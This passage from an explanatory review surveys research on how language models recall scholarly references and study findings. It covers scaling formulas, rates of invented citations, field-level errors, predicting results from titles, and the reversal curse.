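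Li also gives an example of recall becoming more detailed in a later model. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled the existence of the USTC Hackergame, a Chinese hacking contest, but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from the 2023 contest.

### A formula for model size and topic size

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from education and climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. A checking service, SourceVerify, compared the references with bibliographic databases and gave each an authenticity score, which rose for fields that matched a real record and fell for fields that contradicted it. The researchers multiplied authenticity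 by relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the references were real.

They fitted the formula to 16 "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly literature. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Smith and colleagues do not state the unit of P, but only billions fits their results, because using the raw parameter count would give every model a nearly perfect score.

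For a model with 8 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 ≈ −1.06, which gives a quality of 0.26. The same calculation gives the quality for the other combinations.

| Topic | Works (S) | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

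Making a model ten times larger helps as much as increasing the literature on the topic about 1,600-fold. But it takes a much larger model to make up for a topic's obscurity. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural dropout prevention. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are only indications, because they are far beyond the sizes of the models used for the fit.

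The curve has three regimes. In the lowest, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B, from Alibaba, used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and the surname "Smith" appeared in every topic.

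In the middle range, quality rises steadily with model size and topic frequency, and models often retrieve a real paper but get some of its details wrong. Among the Llama models, the share of fully verified references rose from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The share that SourceVerify could not verify fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. The remaining references had errors in some fields or needed human judgment.

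At the ceiling, further growth brings little improvement. The best closed models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85, so the ceiling may be higher than 0.81.

Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference. A network has to store more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one brings up noise from the others. More parameters reduce the noise, and more mentions of a fact in the training data strengthen its signal. This explanation motivated the formula, but the researchers did not strictly derive the formula from it, and they accept that other curves are also consistent with the data.

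Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in quality and topic frequency for another 18%, so the formula leaves about 40% unexplained. Training data matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored 0.05. The study is also correlational. Nobody varied how often a topic appeared in the training data, and S measures that frequency only indirectly. A topic with a larger literature has more papers to remember as well as more mentions of each one.

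A second analysis comes closer to measuring repetition. If models learn references through repetition in their training data, a small model should remember only the most cited papers, and a larger one should also remember less cited ones. Smith and colleagues found this pattern in ten dense models. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Both models chose which papers to list, so these results describe the papers they remember best and may not apply when a user asks about a particular trial.

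Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other authors organised a check of the service and excluded his ratings. Human reviewers agreed with the service in 94% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper, and it did not pass any invented reference in the sample. Its scores may therefore be a little too low, particularly for obscure topics, where records are harder to find.

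### Field by field in a hundred references

The formula treats a reference as a single item, but Niimi (2025) examined the parts separately in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1 produced five references on each of 20 computer-science topics without access to search, and Niimi checked all 100 by hand against Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors in some fields, and 17 matched no known paper.

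For the 68 partly wrong references, Niimi calculated how strongly the correctness of each field went with the logarithm of the paper's citation count.

| Field | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal or conference | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

These figures measure how much a paper's fame helps GPT-4.1 recall each field, not how often it got the field right. In Niimi's plots, accuracy on titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers.

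Language models recall titles and first authors better than volume and page numbers, even though reference lists often print page numbers right beside the title. Niimi attributes this to titles and first authors also appearing in many other places, such as web discussions, while volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. The advantage for titles is partly an artefact of the method, though. Niimi decided whether a paper existed mainly by matching its title, so he was likely to count a reference with a badly garbled title as invented and exclude it from the comparison.

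Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity between the generated references and the real ones. The second, at 1,248 citations, is where references supposedly become almost verbatim. Neither should be taken as a general constant. Niimi rescaled the similarities between the lowest and highest in the sample, so the midpoint depends on those two extremes. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least cited paper in a group that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. All four errors that Niimi prints as examples concern papers above this threshold, with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations.

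One of those errors shows how similar papers can merge. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined familiar details into a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with Goodfellow as first author, in the journal that had published the 2020 article. More repetition would not necessarily prevent such mistakes, since the papers involved are among the most cited in their field. Niimi compares the process to a model of associative memory in which similar stored patterns blend into a false one, but only as an analogy.

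Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of repetition. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024. The models' scores correlated weakly with citations, at 0.15, compared with 0.75 for the similarity scores in Niimi's study. Much of the gap may come from the design. The models were fairly small, and the citation counts dated from May 2026, so many of the citations appeared after the models had finished training. The sample question about titles also contained the title it asked for, which would make it a poor test of memory. Questions about authors, which did not give away the answer, best distinguished highly cited papers from little cited ones.

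### The publication year and the prompt

Niimi concluded from the near-zero correlation for years that they "remain essentially unlearned". On this account, GPT-4.1 usually estimates when research on the topic was most active rather than retrieving the year of the particular paper.

The prompt offers a simpler explanation, since it specified "recent" papers and included a sample record with the year 2023 to show GPT-4.1 how to format its answers. In all four of the printed errors, GPT-4.1 dated the paper 2023, when the true years were 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. It may have copied the year from the sample or produced one that fit the request for recent papers. Another prompt, at the start of Niimi's article, also specified recent papers but contained no sample record, and GPT-4.1 dated its invented reference 2010. This single example is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 copied the year from the sample.

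A wrong year can also make other fields wrong. The 2020 Goodfellow article appeared in volume 63 of a journal that publishes one volume a year, and GPT-4.1 placed its version in volume 66, the right volume for 2023. In another error, it placed a paper in volume 36 of a conference's proceedings, which also fits 2023. GPT-4.1 had apparently learned which volumes match which years, and derived the wrong volume from the wrong year. Niimi's low correlation for volumes may therefore reflect the prompt as well.

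The comparison also left out the 15 completely correct references. GPT-4.1 gave the right year for all of them, and they included some of the most cited papers in the sample, so including them would probably have raised the correlation.

Other tests suggest that models do learn publication years. In Thelwall's study, GPT-4o-mini dated famous articles correctly more often than obscure ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the bibliographic records of 931 papers. The models were given each paper's title and first author and could search the web. The table shows how often they got each remaining field right.

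| Field | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Issue number | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

The models could search, so these results don't measure only memory. But search alone can't easily explain the gap between highly and rarely cited papers, and Rao and Callison-Burch attribute much of it to memory. In the 49 answers GPT-5 gave without searching, nearly all about highly cited papers, it got 85% of the fields right. Issue numbers scored low mostly because of omissions. Across all three groups of papers, the models left out the issue number in 25% of cases and seldom made one up.

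Years are easier for a model to remember than page numbers. A title often narrows the year to a decade or so, which leaves three or four bits to remember, but it gives hardly any clue to the page numbers.

### How often models invent references

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of invented references. The researchers asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30, and checked about 332,000 of them by searching for the titles. Half were invalid. The rates ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. The researchers inspected 400 of the references flagged as invalid by hand and confirmed that 392 were. Some prompts allowed web search, but this had no consistent effect on the rates.

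The study appeared in 2026, but its models date from December 2024 to September 2025. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, also covers mostly small or older ones. Its rates of invented references ran from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Given the same prompts, GPT-5-mini produced about half as many references as Claude Haiku 4.5, and its real ones had a median of 1,036 citations, compared with 362 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini's lower rate may therefore reflect shorter lists of more famous papers, and not only better recall.

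Smith and colleagues' authenticity scores allow a rough estimate of how often models from 2026 invent references. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.92, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.89, GPT-5.4 0.88 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.86. If an invented reference scores 0 and no reference can score more than 1, then Opus 4.6 invented at most about 8% of its references and Sonnet 4.6 at most about 14%. The true rates are probably lower, since mistakes in references to real papers also reduce the average.

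How often a model invents references depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-5 invented half of its references in *GhostCite*, but its authenticity score of 0.88 with Smith and colleagues implies that it invented at most 12% there. Xu and colleagues asked for up to 30 references at a time in a rigid format, and some of their fields, such as digital libraries, were narrow. Smith and colleagues asked for ten, mostly on broader topics. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also found that the task matters. In 36 documents written by four chatbot systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. Without such requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often.

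The invented references in *GhostCite* fit the repetition account fairly well. The valid references that recurred most often across runs were to famous papers, while the invented ones varied much more from run to run. The share of invented references also rose with publication year, from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after the models' training cutoffs. But the models supplied these dates, so the trend would also appear if they tended to give their inventions recent dates. Copying from the prompt also contributed to the inventions. All of Grok 4's references on artificial intelligence were invalid, and most were pieced together from the example papers that Xu and colleagues had included in the prompt.

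Newer models can recall the gist of many papers from the title alone. *Priced Guidance* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers that had topped a popular daily list of AI research. Given only a title, Opus 5 described the paper's problem, method and findings, and another model compared the description with the paper. Scores were high for papers up to November 2025 and dropped sharply for later ones. The drop suggests that much of the earlier success came from memory, because guessing from titles should have worked about as well for the later papers. However, these were among the most widely shared papers in their field. The scoring also allowed for differences in the level of detail, so a description could score well without getting any numbers right.

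### From page numbers to sample sizes

None of these studies asked a model for the number of participants in a named study and scored the answer. Holtdirk and colleagues came closest, but they scored only effect sizes. Smith and colleagues say their formula may not apply to some kinds of fact, including numerical quantities. The claim that models remember sample sizes worse than titles is therefore an inference from how they handle bibliographic records.

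Page numbers and exact sample sizes are both hard to guess from a paper's title. Page numbers probably recur more often, because many reference lists print them and almost none print the number of participants. If models have trouble recalling the page numbers of papers they otherwise remember well, they should have at least as much trouble recalling the sample sizes.

Sample sizes differ from page numbers, which have no connection with what a paper is about. An abstract often gives the sample size in the sentence before the main result, so a model might learn the two together, particularly if later papers repeat them together, as in "a trial of 143 undergraduates found that mindfulness reduced anxiety". Reviews and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also copy sample sizes into tables. A landmark trial's sample size may appear in textbooks, news reports and clinical guidelines,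 and so occur in the training data more often than the title of an ordinary paper.

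## Conclusions guessed from titles and background knowledge

A model can often report a study's conclusion correctly without remembering the study. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The title or topic of a study often reveals the direction of its result.
2. Models predict results well even for studies they have never seen.
3. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers the study.

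The argument works for coarse questions, such as whether an effect was positive or negative, but much less well for fuller descriptions of what a paper did and found.

### What a title gives away

The title of the mindfulness trial states its result, but the same trial could have had a less helpful title.

| Title | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness training reduces exam anxiety in undergraduates | The treatment, the outcome and the result |
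| Effects of mindfulness training on exam anxiety | The treatment and the outcome |
| Does mindfulness training reduce exam anxiety? | The treatment, the outcome and the effect the researchers were looking for |
| Calm before the test | Almost nothing |

The first title states the paper's conclusion, so a model only has to repeat it. To guess the conclusions of the next two, a model needs some idea of how such trials usually turn out. The last title gives little hint of the conclusion, and the name of a court case is usually just as unhelpful.

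Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, measured how well models can predict a study's result from the treatment and outcome alone. They collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, they recorded the treatment, the outcome, the setting and the result, which could be a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, no significant effect, or a mixture. In one test on 273 findings, 19 models predicted the right category 68% of the time on average when given only the treatment and the outcome, and 74% when also given a description of the setting.

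These scores look less impressive given how many of the findings are positive. In the benchmark's main task, which included the setting, Llama 3.2 1B was right on 57% of economics findings and 56% of finance findings. Its average score across the four categories is almost exactly what answering "positive" every time would produce, so it seems to have done that nearly every time. The 19 models averaged 69% in economics and 67% in finance, and the best reached 84%.

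Lee and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict results from word frequencies. It got no more than 47% right in either field, which they take as a sign that word associations alone can't explain the models' success. But the program is a weak baseline, because always answering "positive" would have done better.

### Predicting neuroscience results

The best-known evidence that models can predict unseen results comes from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Its test, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts that the Journal of Neuroscience published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods the same but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". Models and 171 experts then had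 to pick the real abstract from each pair.

The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ))

Here t is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. On average, models chose correctly 81.4% of the time and human experts 63.4%, compared with 50% for random choice. Experts who rated their knowledge of an item's subject most highly were correct only 66.2% of the time.

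The models might have done well on BrainBench because the real abstracts were in their training data, so the researchers ran several checks for memorisation. One compared the perplexity of each abstract with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If a model predicts a text well but zlib compresses it badly, the model has probably memorised it. The researchers found this pattern for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts.

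That check can detect a famous speech that a model has seen many times, but it can't show that a model never saw an abstract or learned nothing from it. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew which papers were in the training data, and those papers scored much like papers that weren't.

In another check, models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have been online as preprints before training ended. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts, so they had no need to detect memorization. The model still beat the experts.

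*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that even models trained on text in reverse order did well on BrainBench. This fits the idea that the models had learned patterns in how methods and results go together.

BrainBench asks models to choose between two versions of an abstract that report different results. Accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues showed the models only the passages that differed, so the models were drawing on the background and methods in the rest of the abstract. A title mostly leaves these out, and stating a finding unprompted is harder than choosing between two finished abstracts. BrainBench therefore doesn't show that models can guess a result from a title.

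Luo and colleagues point out that a model's tendency to blend information from thousands of papers may help it forecast the result of a new experiment. The same tendency leads to false citations and makes the model unreliable when a user wants a fact about one of those papers.

### Predicting survey experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a comparable test in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such people would respond to each experiment's materials, then calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated answers between conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data,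 the correlation was 0.90.

The later journal version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and again reports high correlations for studies that were not public by GPT-4's cutoff, but it also finds that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Both can be true because correlation measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the real values. If three treatments change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every number is wrong. Prediction alone can therefore give the right direction with the wrong numbers, which is what users often get when they ask a chatbot about a study.

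The journal version also tested 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments. The correlations were lower for these, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 did better on the single large experiment in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024). Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

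### Newer tests of prediction and memory

More recent studies have extended these tests to other models and fields. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that language models correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments from well-known economics literature. Those experiments were already published, so the models may have remembered some of the results.

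Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, offer better evidence that models can apply what they learn from some studies to others. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on individual responses drawn from a collection of 210 past experiments with 400,491 participants. For studies left out of this training, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before. Any memory the model had of those studies predated the fine-tuning, so the improvement probably came from training on the other experiments.

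*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate prediction from memory using CRISPR screens, experiments in which researchers alter thousands of genes to find out which ones affect some trait of a cell, such as its resistance to a drug. It described such screens to language models and asked for the 100 genes most likely to matter. A random list would score 0 and a perfect one 1. On screens published after 2021, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the individual models, with 0.157. A list of the genes that had mattered most often in older screens of the same type scored 0.133, so knowing what such screens usually find was enough to reach about 85% of Gemini's score.

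Some of the language models' performance also came from memory. Gemini did better on screens from highly cited papers, whose results are more likely to appear in training data. On 19 screens published after September 2025, language models' scores fell further than those of a small neural network trained only on older screens. But the leading language models still did best on the new screens, so their advantage didn't come only from memory.

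### Right about the finding, unable to name the paper

If models answered questions about published findings from memory, they should often be able to name the paper, and should be right more often when they can. Lee and colleagues tested this on 68 findings, each from a different paper. They gave 19 models each finding's setting, treatment and outcome, but not the result or the paper's title, and asked them to identify the paper. A model succeeded if it correctly gave the title, at least one author and the journal. On average, the 12 closed models, whose weights are not public, succeeded 22.7% of the time, while the seven open models succeeded 0.6% of the time.

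The results behind the averages vary widely. The table shows how often some of the models named the source and how often they correctly predicted results in the benchmark's main task.

| Model | Named the source | Correct in economics | Correct in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
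| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Qwen3 8B could not name a single paper, but in economics it predicted results almost as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. So a model doesn't need to identify a study to predict its result correctly. The two Gemini 3 models lead in every column, perhaps because they remember the papers or because strong models tend to be good at both identifying papers and predicting results.

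To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues tested whether each model predicted more accurately for papers it could name. They found no reliable link, with correlations ranging from −0.12 to 0.14. But with only 68 papers, the test could miss a fairly large effect. By a rough calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro could be 20 percentage points more accurate on papers it can name without the difference reaching statistical significance.

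Lee and colleagues also caution that a model may have learned a finding without being able to identify its source. For example, it might have learned from textbooks that a certain minimum-wage rise did not reduce employment, but be unable to say who showed this. The source test would then count the paper as unrecognised, although the model answered from memory.

Their other checks leave the same uncertainty. They found no significant link between a paper's citation count and the models' accuracy, but the estimate is very imprecise. It is consistent with a thousand extra citations multiplying the odds of a correct prediction by 2.6 or reducing them by a third. In a test on papers released after August 2025, average accuracy fell by about five points for closed models and rose by one point for open ones. But the models in that test were also given the result of a related study, and copying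 that result would have been right 70% of the time in the main version of the task.

### Titles from after the training cutoff

When a paper was published after a model's training cutoff, whatever the model gets right about it must come from the title and background knowledge. Testers can use the model's score on such papers as a baseline for its score on older ones.

In the title-only audit of Claude Opus 5 in *Priced Guidance*, the researchers cut each title at the colon to remove explanatory subtitles. The average score out of 100 was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. AI research may have become harder to predict over time, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point drop in one month.

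Scores fell further for later papers, with Opus 5 averaging about 23 on 127 papers from March to September 2026. This average probably slightly underestimates what guessing can achieve, because the researchers had first excluded any paper on which a tested model scored 80 or more. Even so, it is far too low for guessing to explain most of the earlier success.

The baseline also depends on how readily a model guesses. On the same 127 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 28 and the newer GPT-6 Astra about 2. Astra's knowledge of AI research is unlikely to be worse than Sol's, so it probably declined to describe most of the papers.

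These results limit what guessing can explain. A good guess can give the direction of an effect, but seldom a paper's problem, method and findings together. The main experiment in *Priced Guidance* measured how much information models needed to work out the core idea of a recent paper without seeing its title. The models asked multiple-choice questions and assigned a probability to every option before each answer. The less likely they had thought the correct option, the more bits the answer counted for. Even Claude Fable 5.1, which needed the least help, required a median of 70 bits, while the direction of the mindfulness trial's result takes less than one bit.

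The baseline of 23 applies only to machine-learning papers with shortened titles, and could be much higher in other fields. Many machine-learning titles have an invented name before the colon and an explanation after it. For example, "CalmNet: Predicting exam anxiety from heart rate" would be shortened to "CalmNet", which would give a model very little basis for guessing the paper's conclusion. A model could guess far more from a psychology title that states the result. A tester who wants to know what a model remembers about psychology trials therefore needs a baseline from recent psychology trials, with their titles left intact.

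### How much a correct conclusion proves

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model remembers the mindfulness trial. If it does, it will certainly report the direction correctly. If it doesn't, it will still be right 80% of the time, because most such trials find a benefit. After a correct answer, the probability that the model remembers the trial is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.24.

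The answer has hardly changed anything. If the model instead gives the exact sample size, which it would guess correctly only once in 500 attempts, the probability becomes

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.002) ≈ 0.99.

Conclusions can also be strong evidence of recall if a model with no memory of the study would probably have got them wrong. Null results, surprising results and differences between subgroups are the most useful cases.

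### Null results

A null result is the failure to find a statistically significant effect. The models in *EconCausal* rarely predicted null results, as their average accuracy for each type of result shows.

| Result reported by the study | Correct in economics | Correct in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect | 80% | 81% |
| Negative effect | 66% | 65% |
| No significant effect | 18% | 10% |
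| Mixed effects | 14% | 25% |

If the mindfulness trial had found no effect and had a neutral title, a model with no memory of it would most likely report that the training reduced anxiety. A correct report of no effect would therefore be much better evidence of recall. If the chance of a lucky guess were 18%, as for economics, a correct report would raise the probability that the model remembers the trial from 20% to 58%.

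Models can also be very confident when they get null results wrong. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o's accuracy with the probabilities it gave its answers. For null results in finance, the two differed by 84 percentage points on average, so GPT-4o was usually almost certain of a wrong answer.

The low scores also suggest that the models didn't remember these papers well. All these null results come from papers that leading journals went on to publish, so models with good recall should have recognised more than a tenth or a fifth of them. The two Gemini 3 models, which named the most papers, did best when all four types of result counted equally. We would expect this if memory helps most where guessing fails, though stronger reasoning might have the same effect.

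### Surprising results and subgroups

Some results are surprising because they contradict earlier research. Lee and colleagues matched 415 pairs of comparable findings from papers where one cites the other, and the results differed in 124 of them. They asked the models to predict one finding from each pair. Without seeing the related result, the models were right 83% of the time when the pair agreed and 56% when it disagreed. When they did see it, their accuracy on the disagreeing pairs fell to 44%, mostly because they repeated the related result.

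Lee and colleagues asked five of the models to explain their predictions briefly and had another model classify the errors. In 17.5% of the wrong predictions, the explanation contained unsupported claims about the particular study. A reader could easily mistake these claims for signs that the model remembered the paper.

Subgroup findings are hard to guess because they depend on details that general knowledge of the topic doesn't supply. For instance, mindfulness training might help first-year students but not final-year students. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of a treatment depends on something else in this way. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Chen and colleagues found that field experiments on ethnicity, social norms and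 ethical dilemmas were also hard to predict.

Titles that ask a question can help show whether a model is remembering a paper's finding or guessing it. Suppose two trials are both called "Does mindfulness training reduce exam anxiety?", but only one found a benefit. A model that only guesses will probably answer yes for both. If a model answers correctly for both when given the authors and years, it has probably remembered at least the trial with the null result.

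All of this evidence concerns predictions, but a user who cites a study wants to know what it found. *EconCausal* gave models no titles and asked them for the most likely result. A title might help a model retrieve the true result, or lead it to decline if it doesn't remember the study. The low scores on null results therefore indicate which mistakes a model is likely to make when it guesses, but they don't measure how often models misreport null results when asked about a named paper.

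## Facts stored but not recalled, or recalled without their source

A model can answer a question about a study wrongly even if it has learned the correct answer. To cite the mindfulness trial faithfully from memory, a model must have stored the number 143, produce it when asked, and connect it to this trial. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Given the trial's abstract up to the words "We recruited", a model may continue with "143 undergraduates", yet answer "120" when a user asks how many people took part. It may also correctly describe a trial of 143 students but credit it to the wrong authors.

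### Encoded but not known

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI each question eight times, both with and without reasoning (intermediate text that a model can generate before it answers). This produced about 4.5 million responses.

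Each question received a grade, g = c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and vague answers, which were rare, did not count. The grades then decided two things about each fact:

- A model has encoded the fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the original context. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia text from just before the answer. In the other, it reads the same text with a question in place of the last sentence.
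- A model knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions. Two are direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two are reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"), each pair in two wordings.

The encoding tasks never allowed reasoning, because a model might otherwise work out an answer it had not stored.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning, but only 11% or 12% with it. Across the models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as a sign that reasoning mostly helps a model reach what it has stored.

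Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A model must pass at least one of two tasks to count as having encoded a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. If it had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. That is close to the real results, even though no task in this example is harder than any other. The example probably exaggerates the effect, because the real tasks all concern the same fact and so are not independent. When only the direct questions counted, GPT-5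 still failed on 17% of its encoded facts, so the recall problem is real, but smaller than in the headline figures.

### The reversal curse

A model may recall a fact in one direction but not in reverse. For example, it may be able to name the place where Oasis first played, but not the band that first played there. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on statements about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order.

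| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the data.

Models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that names Daphne Barrington before her film teaches a model to produce the film after her name, but not her name after the film. Models easily infer the reverse when the statement is in their context, so the failure isn't one of logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy almost equal in the two directions.

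Real facts usually appear in both orders somewhere, so the effect is weaker for them. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of those same parents, it was right 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. In the newer test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones, and reasoning reduced the gap from nine points to two.

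Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and merely fail to retrieve it. But the options themselves may help the model answer. If "Oasis" is on the list, a model can use its forward association from Oasis to the Boardwalk to pick the answer. The result shows that models can recognize the answer to a reverse question, but not that they store a backward association.

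For the mindfulness trial, the forward question is "How many participants did this trial have?" and the reverse one is "Which study had 143 participants?" The trial's title comes before its sample size in the article, so the forward question matches the order in training. In the closest experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on their fictional biographies, then asked the models to name people from their birth dates. Accuracy was near zero, even when the question included all the other facts about the person and asked only for a first name.

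The reverse question about the trial also has no unique answer. If one trial in 500 has exactly 143 participants, then 100,000 trials include about 200 of that size. A user who half remembers "that study with 143 students" needs to add the topic and the outcome before a wrong answer is evidence about the model's memory.

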